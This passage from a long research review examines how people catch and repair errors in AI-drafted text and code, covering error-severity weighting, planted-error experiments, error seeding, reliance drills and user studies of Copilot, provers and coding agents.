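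Agreement can be low even without severity levels. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) sets out 59 kinds of error for AI-drafted replies to patients. One physician labelled 100 drafts, and an AI checker that could see similar past replies matched the physician's labels exactly on 50 of them. Without the past replies, it matched on 33. Because only one physician labelled the drafts, these figures don't show how well two physicians would agree.

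The list classifies errors by type but doesn't weight them, so a lack of empathy counts as much as a misreading of the patient's question. Chen and colleagues labelled the drafts rather than the replies clinicians sent, so their counts may include errors that clinicians repaired.

### Who should choose the weights

According to *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial, no single set of weights suits every translation, because an error that is critical in one project may be minor in another. The project manager should choose weights that fit what the client asked for. This makes sense for a business, but it makes results from different projects hard to compare and gives the choice to someone who may not suffer from the errors. A tenant who plans a budget around the rent brief might weight a wrong rent much more heavily than the charity does.

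Researchers usually prefer fixed weights, which make comparison easier but are hard to justify. Lommel and colleagues recommend exponential steps between levels because the risk grows, but they don't measure whether a critical error does 25 times as much harm as a minor one. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* tried several sets of weights and found that 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable rankings, but weights can give stable rankings without accurately reflecting the harm.

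Where people can estimate how much time or money each error will later take, those estimates are better weights than points. If the charity loses two minutes to a missing comma and 600 minutes to a wrong rent, the ratio is 300, far above any of the published ones. Lijo's break-even error cost is another way to put a value on an error. People should choose the weights before seeing the results, because anyone who knows which errors D and E left can choose weights that favor one of them.

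The alternative to a single total is to report the number of errors at each severity level, as Wang and colleagues did. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, also grades how serious failures are. A total hides differences in severity. One analysis in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* counted a passage as faulty if its penalty reached 5 points, to allow several minor errors but no major ones, but five ordinary minor errors also reach that threshold.

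Separate counts can often settle a ranking without any agreement on weights. With three levels, the total penalty is

$$P=w_1N_{\text{all}}+(w_2-w_1)N_{\text{major or worse}}+(w_3-w_2)N_{\text{critical}}$$

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights for minor, major and critical errors. If one editor has no more errors than another on any of the three counts, and fewer on at least one, that editor wins under any weights that rise with severity. For example, an editor who leaves one major and one minor error always beats one who leaves one critical and two minor errors. D and E are a harder case, because D has fewer errors overall and E has fewer serious ones. A researcher can then report that E is better if a critical error counts for more than four minor ones, and let readers decide whether it does.

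## Experiments that plant errors in AI drafts

Researchers can only weight errors that somebody has found. If the editor and the auditor both miss a wrong rent figure, the brief appears to have no errors and the editor gets full marks. Planting errors solves much of this problem, because researchers have a complete list of them before anyone starts editing.

### Building the experiment

The first decision is which kinds of error to plant. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), which studies how AI models revise faulty answers, uses four kinds. In the housing analyst's rent brief, they might look like this:

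| Kind of error | Correct draft | Draft with the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Rents rose fastest in the north of the borough | Rents rose fastest in the south of the borough |
| Crucial omission | The average excludes social housing | The sentence is missing |
| Causality inversion | Rents rose because fewer flats were empty | Fewer flats were empty because rents rose |
| Operator reversal | Tenants need savings of at least £1,000 | Tenants need savings of at most £1,000 |

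The paper's entity-swap prompt asks a language model to write the faulty text, log exactly what it swapped and rate how hard the error would be for a general reader to spot. The auditor can use the log as an answer key, but the difficulty rating is only the model's estimate until someone tests it on people.

The researchers also choose how often errors occur. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) set the error rate at 10%, 30% or 50% for 577 participants who used an AI system to make diagrams.

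Some drafts should contain no errors, to show what people change when nothing is wrong. The correct parts of a faulty draft can also reveal needless changes, but an editor who has found one wrong figure may become suspicious of the others. Researchers have to check the clean drafts thoroughly first, because an editor who repairs an error they overlooked will seem to have made a needless change.

Ideally, half the participants get a draft with a planted error and half get the same draft without it, so that the groups differ only in the error. They edit with the sources they would have at work. An auditor then uses the log to score each finished text unit by unit, including any failed repairs and needless changes.

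### Estimating the errors nobody found

Software engineers have long planted errors for another purpose, which is to estimate how many real ones remain in a program. The method is known as error seeding. If testers find most of the planted errors, they have probably found most of the real ones too:

$$\text{estimated natural errors}=\text{natural errors found}\times\frac{\text{errors planted}}{\text{planted errors found}}$$

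Suppose a researcher plants 10 errors in a long AI-written report. The editors find 8 of them, along with 12 of the chatbot's own errors. If they also found 80% of the chatbot's errors, the chatbot made 15 errors and 3 are still in the report. This estimate is rough, because it would fall to about 1 if the editors had found one more planted error and rise to about 5 if they had found one fewer.

Using planted errors to estimate how many natural errors editors missed assumes that editors are equally likely to find both kinds. If they find 80% of the planted errors and 12 natural ones, the estimate is 15 natural errors in total, with 3 missed. But if they actually found only 50% of the natural errors, the total is 24 and they missed 12.

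Estimating each kind of error separately makes it more plausible to assume that editors find natural errors at the same rate as planted ones. Suppose editors find 9 of 10 planted wrong figures but only 2 of 10 planted omissions, along with 18 natural wrong figures and 2 natural omissions. The separate estimates are 20 natural wrong figures and 10 natural omissions, which leaves 10 natural errors undiscovered. Pooling the two kinds would give an estimate of about 16 undiscovered errors.

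Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, suggests using this kind of calculation to estimate how common each type of error is in scientific papers. He points out that the formula divides by zero when nobody catches any planted errors of a given type. This is a risk with omissions, which made up all seven errors that no AI system caught in his benchmark of 100 errors planted in psychology papers.

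### Faulty plans and prompts to reflect

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the plan that an AI system shows before its draft. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up council meeting minutes. Three of the plans had one planted fault each: an inappropriate step, a missing step, or several irrelevant steps. The other two had no planted fault. Each draft followed its plan, including any planted fault.

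Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. One group then clicked to continue. A second group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan, a third what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a fourth answered both questions. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted fault. Nobody edited the drafts, so the study measures whether people noticed a fault but not whether they could repair it.

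People who considered the AI's assumptions overlooked significantly fewer faults than people who considered what might go wrong, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked no question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance, which is more than this comparison supports. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected clean work. Participants found the two questions together the most helpful, but the combination didn't significantly improve their feedback.

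A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions question goes with the least accurate feedback, and people seem to judge faulty work better than clean work. The raw results show the opposite on both points, so the statistical model may have predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback by mistake. If it did, the adjusted results would favour the assumptions question even over no question (odds ratio 0.45). Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the difference between the two questions in the raw results is the safer finding.

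Each kind of fault appeared in only one task, so the study can't show which kind people overlook most, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. One of the clean tasks was a persuasive essay, and a participant might reject an unconvincing essay for good reasons even if its plan had no planted fault. The scoring would count that rejection as underreliance.

### Five ways to use a wrong suggestion

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2025), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues let people edit the AI's drafts, and used errors that a language model had actually made. The researchers read 302 conversations about staff policies at their own company and picked eight in which an employee had just asked a question. The AI's suggested reply was correct in four of these and a hallucination in the other four, meaning that it sounded relevant but had no basis in the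 company's documents. Thirty-four employees each replied to all eight questions, producing 272 replies. They had the relevant document and instructions warning that the AI could be wrong.

They used text from 92% of the correct suggestions and 13% of the wrong ones. By this measure, they told the two apart very well.

When people used a wrong suggestion, they did so in five ways. In one task, an employee wanted to pay for a hotel on a personal trip, and the AI wrongly said that the employee could use the company credit card.

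| What the person did | Reply to the employee | Wrong statement kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the suggestion | You may use the company card | Yes |
| Copied it with a minor edit | You may use the company card you were given | Yes |
| Copied it and cut some words | A shorter version of the same answer | Yes |
| Copied it and added the correct answer | You may use the company card; book with your personal card | Yes, next to its correction |
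| Copied it and added other material from the document | You may use the company card; please read the travel policies | Yes |

In the fourth way, the person knew or found the right answer and added it, but left the wrong one in, so the employee gets two contradictory instructions. This fits neither accepting nor rejecting. Unit-level scoring would record one residual error and one correct addition.

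The study also shows why an audit can't rely on software logs. The researchers judged that 142 replies used the AI's text, but in 45 of these the participant never pressed the copy button. One participant first wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's wrong suggestion and typed a version of it.

Replies scored an average of 5.77 on six quality questions when the suggestion was correct and 4.34 when it was wrong. Copied errors can explain only about half of this drop, because the average would have fallen by less than 0.8 even if every reply that used a wrong suggestion had scored zero. The rest must come from people who ignored the wrong suggestion but wrote poor replies themselves.

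A likely reason is that the AI failed on the harder questions. For example, when an employee asked how many days of maternity leave she would get, the best reply was to admit not knowing and send her to her manager. The wrong and correct suggestions belonged to different questions, so the study can't separate the effect of a bad suggestion from that of a hard question. Giving half the participants a corrected version of the same suggestion would have separated the two effects.

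Ashktorab and colleagues also sort participants into types, and report that "underreliers", people who never used a correct suggestion, wrote nearly as well as people who relied on the AI appropriately. They count 19 underreliers, including six who also overrelied. Those 19 would have ignored 76 of the 136 correct suggestions, but the 92% figure implies that only about 11 were ignored. The comparison between types is therefore hard to trust.

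### Doctors' replies to patients

Biro and colleagues published a simulation closer to everyday work in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-written draft, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors edited out the errors before "sending" the replies.

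According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. If that range covers the four errors, the failure rate for each was between 65% and 75%. These rates are very uncertain because the sample is so small. A rate of 65%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 85%. Even 41% would be worrying, because Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes the missed mistakes as critical.

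The figure combines doctors who never noticed an error with any who noticed it but corrected it badly. That makes it the right measure for patient safety, but it doesn't show which of the two problems needs attention. The 14 drafts without errors could reveal needless changes, although a doctor may also rewrite a sound reply to make it warmer or to mention something about the patient.

The doctors did far worse than the office workers who answered questions about company policy, but this doesn't show that doctors are worse editors, because the tasks differed. The office workers had a short document containing the relevant policy, half of the AI suggestions they saw were wrong, and a reply counted as a success if it used none of the AI's text. The doctors had to find and correct an error in a draft, and more than three-quarters of their drafts had no errors.

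Results from real drafts can be more encouraging. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition had produced those notes, and a misheard word often makes a sentence read oddly, which gives a reviewer more clues than a fluent reply with the wrong advice. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

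### Highlighting doubtful passages

Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested whether software could direct people's attention to errors. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the experiment. The participants were all research professionals at Accenture, 140 of them according to Fortune (2024). They had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles, starting from ChatGPT text that they could use as much or as little as they liked.

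One group saw the text without highlighting. A second group saw possible errors highlighted in orange and, below the text, a blue list of items from the prompt that the draft had left out. A third group saw both, as well as purple highlighting on passages that matched the prompt or trusted sources. The researchers planted some further errors and left them unhighlighted.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and matches |
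|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

The group without highlighting missed 31% more errors than the others in the first summary and 10% more in the second. These relative figures don't show what share of the errors that group caught, which could be almost all or almost none.

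The result for omissions is clearer. Highlighting roughly tripled the share of omissions that people detected, but they still missed about half, even though the software had listed them. Some participants may have decided that a missing item didn't matter. Marking the passages that were probably right made the work much slower and didn't help people find more omissions.

The main doubt is whether a real product would work as well, because the tool was hypothetical and the researchers produced the highlights with a mixture of algorithms and human judgement. An automatic checker would probably flag more correct passages and miss more wrong ones. People might then read unhighlighted passages less carefully. The planted errors without highlights could have tested this, but the article doesn't report them separately from the highlighted errors. It also doesn't report how many needless changes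 people made.

Participants in all three groups gave almost the same answer when the researchers asked whether they were now more aware of what errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Renée Gosline, one of the MIT researchers, who sees this as a sign of overconfidence. It could also mean that the highlights helped people with the text in front of them but taught them little about errors in general.

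### Planted and natural errors

In any planted-error study, people might catch natural errors at a different rate. Planted errors are often too easy to find. Litvak had to replace his first set because AI systems found them easily. A planted error can also contradict the rest of the draft. If a researcher changes a rent figure but not the percentage calculated from it, an attentive editor will notice the mismatch. A chatbot that got the rent wrong would probably have calculated a matching percentage. Ghosh and colleagues avoided such mismatches by letting each draft follow its faulty plan.

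Researchers can make planted errors too hard to find. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, uses a language model to discard any planted error that an AI reviewer could easily identify. This keeps the benchmark difficult for AI systems, but people given the remaining errors might well catch a smaller share of them than of the errors they meet at work.

It is better to base planted errors on real ones. For *Beyond the Chat*, the researchers collected serious errors that their writing assistant had made in an earlier study, then used these as examples when they told it to make subtle mistakes. Researchers can also take a draft in which an AI system made real errors, correct it by hand, and give the faulty version to half the participants and the corrected version to the rest. The errors are then natural, and each faulty draft still has a correct version to compare it with.

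Researchers can also test directly whether editors catch planted and natural errors at the same rate. Suppose editors find 80% of the planted errors in a set of drafts, along with 20 natural ones. Error seeding then gives an estimate of 25 natural errors in total (20 ÷ 0.8). If a panel of experts spends a week on the same drafts and lists 40 natural errors, the editors found at most half of the natural errors, since the panel may have missed some too.

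The frequency of errors matters as much as their difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues planted faults in three of five tasks, Ashktorab and colleagues chose wrong suggestions for half of theirs, and 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation had errors. As in Lijo's cost model, a sensible person checks less when errors are rarer, so these experiments may greatly overstate the share of errors people catch in work where few drafts are wrong.

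Participants may also guess that they are being tested. Ashktorab and colleagues told theirs to verify the AI's suggestions, and Ghosh and colleagues offered a bonus for good feedback. Both probably made people more careful than usual. But in a simulation no patient will read the reply, so a doctor may take less care than at work. Finding out which effect is larger requires observing people doing their actual jobs.

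### Reliance drills

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose running reliance drills in real workplaces, in which an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse and checks whether the user notices. They compare the drills to the fake scam emails that many companies send to their own staff.

The main example is again a doctor who edits AI-drafted emails to patients. In about one in a thousand emails, the system adds a small but medically important mistake. If the doctor tries to send the email, the system blocks it, alerts the doctor to the mistake and records a possible case of overreliance. A language model can produce these mistakes. When given a suitable instruction, GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, confidently attributed a heart sound to the wrong condition in an exam question that it usually answers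 correctly.

A drill avoids two weaknesses of laboratory experiments. The doctor is doing real work and doesn't know when the test will come, and planting one error in a thousand emails hardly changes how often drafts are wrong.

The most serious objection is that a planted error could hurt someone. Blocking the email helps, but before pressing send, a doctor who believes the mistake might repeat it on the phone. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills in an emergency and require investigators to trace and correct any harm afterwards. Where mistakes could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

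Hunter and colleagues worry that drills will make employees anxious about being tricked at any moment, and that some will switch to AI tools their employer doesn't monitor. Others may become so suspicious that they reject good drafts. The paper proposes debriefing employees after each drill, then training those who keep failing. An employer could also announce the programme in advance and keep only the timing secret, which would make the deception easier to justify.

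Rare drills reveal little about any one person. A doctor who handles 20 drafts a day for 250 days a year would see about five planted errors in that time. A doctor who catches 90% of them would still have a 41% chance of missing at least one, so a single miss is weak grounds for sending a doctor on a training course. A hospital with 100 such doctors would run 500 drills a year and could estimate its overall catch rate to within about four percentage points.

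Missing a planted error doesn't prove overreliance either. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following the AI on a problem the person would have solved better alone, and they assume that any email with a harmful mistake meets this definition. But if real errors are rare enough, checking takes more time than it saves, as in Lijo's model, and a doctor might do more good by seeing another patient.

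Hunter and colleagues suggest a trial of whether drills work. About 150 medical students would answer multiple-choice questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. If the last group scored lower overall than the group using AI normally, the drills may have made students too suspicious. The trial would be cheap, but a multiple-choice answer can't be partly correct, as a draft can, and students in an exam already expect to be tested. A more useful trial would randomly assign clinics to run drills or not, then audit ordinary emails from both groups for remaining errors and needless changes.

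## User studies of partly correct code

Programmers can check a draft by running it, whereas a doctor can check a drafted email only by reading it and looking things up. Programmers write tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Errors in code are therefore often easier to find than errors in text, and researchers have a more reliable standard for scoring the finished work.

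Passing the tests doesn't prove that code is right, though. Suppose a function should return the absolute value of a number but returns every number unchanged. It passes tests with 0, 3 and 7 but fails one with −5. A careless programmer could add a line that returns 5 for −5. The function would then pass all four tests but still be wrong for −6. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, therefore call a fix valid if it removes the observed failures, and correct only if it removes the fault behind them.

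A program prover rules out such tricks by checking mathematically whether code meets a written specification for every permitted input. But the specification can be wrong too. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a clock program had a rule that let users set the hour to 24. The prover could detect this because a second rule limited hours to 0 through 23. If both rules had allowed 24, the faulty clock would presumably have passed.

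### Better than working alone

The first studies of people working with faulty AI code used models that are now very dated. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required?*, interviewed 11 software engineers about a function that the model TransCoder had translated from Java into Python. In its developers' tests, TransCoder's first choice was correct only 35% of the time. The translation in the interviews contained a real error in a loop that made it return wrong values, and several engineers noticed the error.

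The engineers were willing to use such a tool as long as its code went through the same tests and reviews as a colleague's. They cared less about understanding how the model had produced the code. They were giving opinions about a tool none of them had used at work, and none of them had to repair the translation.

A year later, the same group ran an experiment in which 32 engineers translated two Java programs into Python, one with AI translations to work from and one without (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2022, *Better Together?*). The researchers allowed 30 minutes for each program, which they knew was too short to finish. Participants left 0.31 errors per line of code with the AI translations, compared with 0.63 without them. The share of methods (the functions that make up each program) that worked correctly rose from 31.4% to 50.9%.

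The AI translations also changed which errors remained. The published percentages imply roughly these totals:

| Kind of error in the finished code | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code or documentation | 275 | 71 |
| Java left in the Python, and similar language errors | 331 | 181 |
| Mistranslated statements | 112 | 281 |
| Irrelevant extra code | 24 | 64 |

People working alone left many gaps because they ran out of time. People with a draft left far fewer gaps but mistranslated about two and a half times as many statements. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because the people working alone couldn't mistranslate statements they never reached. But the next programmer will easily notice a missing method and may not notice a wrong condition inside a complete one, so the halved error rate probably overstates the benefit.

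The drafts also account for much of the improvement. The average unedited AI translation had 0.37 errors per line, so a participant could have beaten the average unaided result by submitting it unread. Weisz and colleagues therefore compared each participant's code with the translations that person had received. Seventeen participants had a lower error rate than their best translation, six stayed within the range of their translations, and nine did worse than their worst one. The improvements averaged 0.11 errors per line and the deteriorations 0.04. However, participants made no net improvement in the share of correct methods.

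Many participants never ran their code, though running it would have exposed many of the errors. Only recent practice clearly predicted improvement. The odds of improving on the draft were about 15 times higher for people who had used Python in the past month than for those who had used it only within the past year, though with 32 participants this estimate is very rough.

Half the participants received five alternative translations instead of one. They found the work more frustrating and mentally demanding, and their code was no better.

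### The trouble with repairing someone else's code

A programmer who notices an error may still be unable to fix it. In *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022), 24 people, nearly all students, each wrote one short Python program with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and another with ordinary autocomplete. Five participants failed to finish within 20 minutes with Copilot and two with autocomplete, a difference that could be due to chance.

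Participants who finished were about a minute faster on average with Copilot, but the difference could be due to chance. Counting each unfinished attempt as 20 minutes makes the two tools almost equal. Even so, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot.

Three of the five failures with Copilot began with incorrect code. The participants recognised the errors but underestimated the work needed to fix them. One participant was writing a program to collect the links from a web page, and Copilot suggested searching the page's text for a pattern. Such patterns are extremely hard to get right for web pages, and using the page's structure works better. The participant spent the 20 minutes trying to repair the pattern.

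The participant repaired the draft when redoing it would have been quicker. A hit rate wouldn't capture this mistake, because the participant found the error. Repairing the draft still counts as overreliance, since the participant kept an approach they should have discarded.

Twelve participants tried to repair faulty suggestions, though five of them would do so only if the code was easy to read. Another seven said they would delete the whole suggestion and write their own. Unit-level scoring would count every correct line they deleted as underreliance. That seems unfair to someone who would need longer to work out which lines are correct than to start again.

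Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, found that programmers' willingness to repair depends on whether they already know what they want to write. They watched 20 programmers use Copilot and identified two modes of use:

| | Acceleration | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| What the programmer knows | What to write next | Not yet how to proceed |
| How they check a suggestion | Glance at its shape and a few expected names | Read it closely, run it, look up documentation |
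| What they do if it is nearly right | Usually reject it, unless the repair is obvious | Often accept it and edit it |
| Total time observed | 104.7 minutes | 248.6 minutes |

In acceleration mode, one programmer accepted a call to a function named "handshake", checked and found that no such function existed, and corrected the name without losing concentration. In exploration mode, another accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify.

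The distinction affects whether researchers can use Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, RAIR and RSR, which need the person's own first answer. Programmers in acceleration mode have at least a rough answer because they already have the line in mind, but those in exploration mode usually don't. People spent most of their time in exploration mode and accepted the largest partly correct drafts there.

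Participants checked code more carefully in exploration mode, but they didn't always manage to repair it. One participant's program failed because Copilot's code opened a file for reading only, and the program then tried to write to it. The participant spent a long time adding unrelated code and never found the cause. Another said they would rather make their own mistakes, because they would at least understand the code.

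Some participants also became more confident that a function was the right one when several of Copilot's suggestions used it. Copilot could show up to ten suggestions side by side, but they all came from the same model, so they could easily share an error. Barke and colleagues didn't count the errors left in the finished programs, so their study can't show how often this confidence was misplaced.

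### Checking after accepting

Programmers may accept a suggestion before deciding whether it is right. One participant in Vaithilingam and colleagues' study accepted some code and said, "Not exactly sure what this does. I'll figure it out later". Some participants later spent a lot of time tracking down errors in code they had accepted this way.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, gave this behaviour its own category, "deferring thought for later", in which a programmer accepts a suggestion without fully verifying it but plans to do so afterwards. To measure how programmers spend their time, they recorded 21 of them using Copilot. Each programmer then watched their own recording and labelled what they had been doing between one recorded event, such as the appearance of a suggestion, and the next, which produced 3,137 labelled segments covering 1,096 suggestions.

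Programmers can have good reasons to accept a suggestion before judging it. Copilot displayed suggestions in a single colour, and the editor applied its usual colour coding, which is easier to read, only after they were accepted. When Copilot offered one line at a time, it also made sense to accept several lines and judge them together.

The usual logs are misleading when programmers defer checking a suggestion until after they accept it. If a programmer looks at a suggestion for two seconds, accepts it and later spends 40 seconds checking it, a log that measures only the time before acceptance records two seconds. When Mozannar and colleagues accounted for activities like this, their estimate of the time programmers spent interacting with suggestions nearly doubled.

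Even that estimate may be too low, because each segment could have only one label, and the label had to describe the typing if the programmer typed anything. Someone who checked a suggestion for 30 seconds and then wrote a line of new code would label the whole segment as writing.

Researchers should therefore score reliance by the code that the programmer hands over, not by what they accept while working. Accepting a wrong line is overreliance if the programmer forgets to come back to it, but not if they repair it ten minutes later, though that may be an inefficient way to work. The labels show that programmers planned to check later, but counting the checks that never happened would require a list of the errors in each suggestion.

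### What programmers overlook

In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code Using IDE and Eye Tracking*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to study how 28 participants checked and repaired Copilot's code in three software projects. The researchers told only some participants that an AI had written the code, and the others often didn't realise it had. Participants switched frequently between the code and its comments, and tended to delete and rewrite code.

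Participants who knew the code's origin performed better, but they also searched more, used Copilot more often and reported a heavier mental workload. Telling people where code came from is easy, and it seems to help by making them put in more effort. Programmers who use an assistant every day already know the origin, so they may not get the same benefit.

Running code doesn't help when the error is in an explanation. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found incorrect information in 52% of them. In a small user study, participants overlooked the wrong information 39% of the time. Without a matching false-alarm rate, this miss rate doesn't measure their sensitivity. The answers also came from an early version of ChatGPT, so the 52% figure is weak evidence about current models.

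Security flaws are a harder case, because a program can do everything its user asks and still let an attacker in. The results of two experiments seem to conflict on whether AI assistants make such flaws more common. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people security-related tasks, such as encrypting a message. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one.

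The two results are compatible. Sandoval and colleagues' limit allows for a small increase in security bugs, and their task was mostly ordinary programming, where such bugs come from careless memory handling. In Perry and colleagues' tasks, participants often had to know which encryption methods are safe. Someone without that knowledge has no reason to doubt a suggestion that runs. Perry and colleagues also found that participants who trusted the assistant less and reworked their requests more wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. This may only mean that people who know more about security both use the assistant this way and write safer code.

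### Highlighting the doubtful parts

If programmers overlook errors, software could point out where to look. A language model produces code one token (a symbol, a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability, so the software could highlight tokens that had a low probability. In their 2021 interviews, Weisz and colleagues showed engineers a version of the translation with such tokens in red. They report that the highlighting and a menu of alternative translations helped the engineers understand the output and find bugs, but they had no comparison group.

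Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared three conditions with 30 programmers. The code had no highlights, highlights on the least probable tokens, or highlights on the tokens that a second model predicted a programmer would be most likely to edit. Highlighting the least probable tokens was no better than highlighting nothing. When the predicted edits were highlighted, programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes, and they preferred this version.

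A token often has a low probability only because there were several good ways to continue. Suppose a program stores a list of rents. The model might give the names "rents", "prices" and "amounts" a probability of about a third each, although any of them would work. It might then write "more than" with a probability of 95%, because that is common in similar programs, when the charity's rule is "at least". Highlighting improbable tokens would mark the harmless name but not the error. A model trained on edits can learn that programmers rarely change names and often correct conditions.

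Programmers don't edit errors they fail to notice, so a model trained to predict their edits will tend to leave those errors unmarked. It will also learn their needless changes. The method can therefore save time on errors that programmers would probably have found anyway, but it is less likely to expose security flaws that most of them miss. Training the model on errors that testers or auditors found later would help.

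### When software finds the error

A prover gives more information than highlighting. It tries to prove that the code meets its specification and, if it can't, reports which rule may be broken. In a debugging experiment, Huang and colleagues gave volunteers up to two hours to fix nine faulty programs written in Eiffel. Everyone could run a prover as often as they liked. Ten participants could also consult GPT-4o mini, and the other 15 worked without AI.

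The group without AI fixed more programs correctly and submitted fewer incorrect ones. Nobody with AI solved the hardest task. The groups were small, and Huang and colleagues rightly avoided statistical tests. All four volunteers who did not turn up were from the AI group, which may have made the groups less comparable. The model was also weak by current standards and was probably poor at Eiffel, a rare language.

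The recordings are more informative than the totals. They show participants losing time in what Huang and colleagues call hallucination loops. The model suggested a plausible fix, the prover rejected it, and the participant adjusted the fix and tried again, often without understanding why it had failed. Because the prover rejected wrong fixes, participants could hardly have mistaken them for right ones.

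In another case of a partly correct draft, one participant received a list of suggestions that included the correct fix among several irrelevant ones. They tried the suggestions one at a time and gave up before reaching the correct fix, discarding it with the rest.

Half the participants with AI never pasted any of its code, and pasted code ended up in a final version only once. Novice programmers seemed to do better with AI and experienced ones without it, though each subgroup had only a few people. Experienced programmers averaged 4.9 prompts, compared with 25 for novices.

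The prover let participants detect errors with almost no effort, yet many programs remained wrong because participants couldn't repair them. Lijo's cost model omits this problem because it assumes every repair succeeds.

Better explanations may help with the repair itself. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) worked with tools that scan code for security flaws without running it. These tools raise many false alarms, so a programmer must decide whether a warning is real before fixing the code. In the newest version of Johnson and colleagues' software, an AI system explains each warning after consulting the project's code and the rule that triggered it.

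Twenty-four participants used this version and an older one. With the new version, the odds of proposing a correct fix were 2.6 times higher. If half the fixes had been correct with the old version, about 72% would be correct with the new one. Participants didn't trust the new explanations more, and they were not measurably better at deciding which warnings were real. Johnson and colleagues caution that the experiment can't show the two versions are equally good for that decision. The new version changed several features at once, so the improvement in fixes may not come from the explanations' closer link to the code.

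### Reviewing changes made by coding agents

Most of these studies gave people a few lines or a single function at a time. A coding agent, by contrast, edits several files and runs tests on its own, then hands over the whole change. The reviewer usually sees a diff, which shows the lines the agent added or removed.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a typical situation in which the tests pass and the diff is short, but the reviewer can't tell from this whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters. In a large organisation, running every test on every change may be too slow, and neither the agent nor the reviewer looks at the whole system. A finished change is also weak evidence of success. In one evaluation Jarmak describes, a model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them.

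Omissions are a particular problem because a diff shows only what changed. Suppose the housing charity's programmer asks an agent to store rents by the week instead of by the month. The agent correctly changes the database, the program that imports the rents and the web page that displays them. It overlooks a fourth program, which calculates grant requests and still treats every rent as monthly. The charity now asks for less than a quarter of the money it needs. A reviewer could read the whole diff carefully without seeing the error, because the fourth program isn't in it.

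In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open issues in software projects they had contributed to before. The developers resolved about half of the issues. Those who worked through an issue in steps succeeded more often than those who asked for a complete solution at once, and those who worked with the agent to revise its output also did better. The developers chose how to work, so the issues they tried to solve all at once may have differed from the others. The study measures whether they resolved each issue, not how many of the agent's errors they found. METR's developer trials mainly measure how long the work takes.

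Few controlled studies have yet tested how well people find and repair known errors in an agent's multi-file changes. Some earlier findings probably apply here. Reviewers now have to defer checking, because the agent makes dozens of decisions before anyone sees the first. They also face code they didn't write, as Barke and colleagues' participants did in exploration mode, and are likely to have the same difficulty finding the cause of a failure. Working in steps gives them less unfamiliar code to understand at once.

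The old error rates don't apply to current models, which are far better than TransCoder or the first version of Copilot. The quick glance programmers give a suggestion in acceleration mode is also a poor guide to how they review a large change, because they rarely have the whole solution to a large change in mind beforehand.

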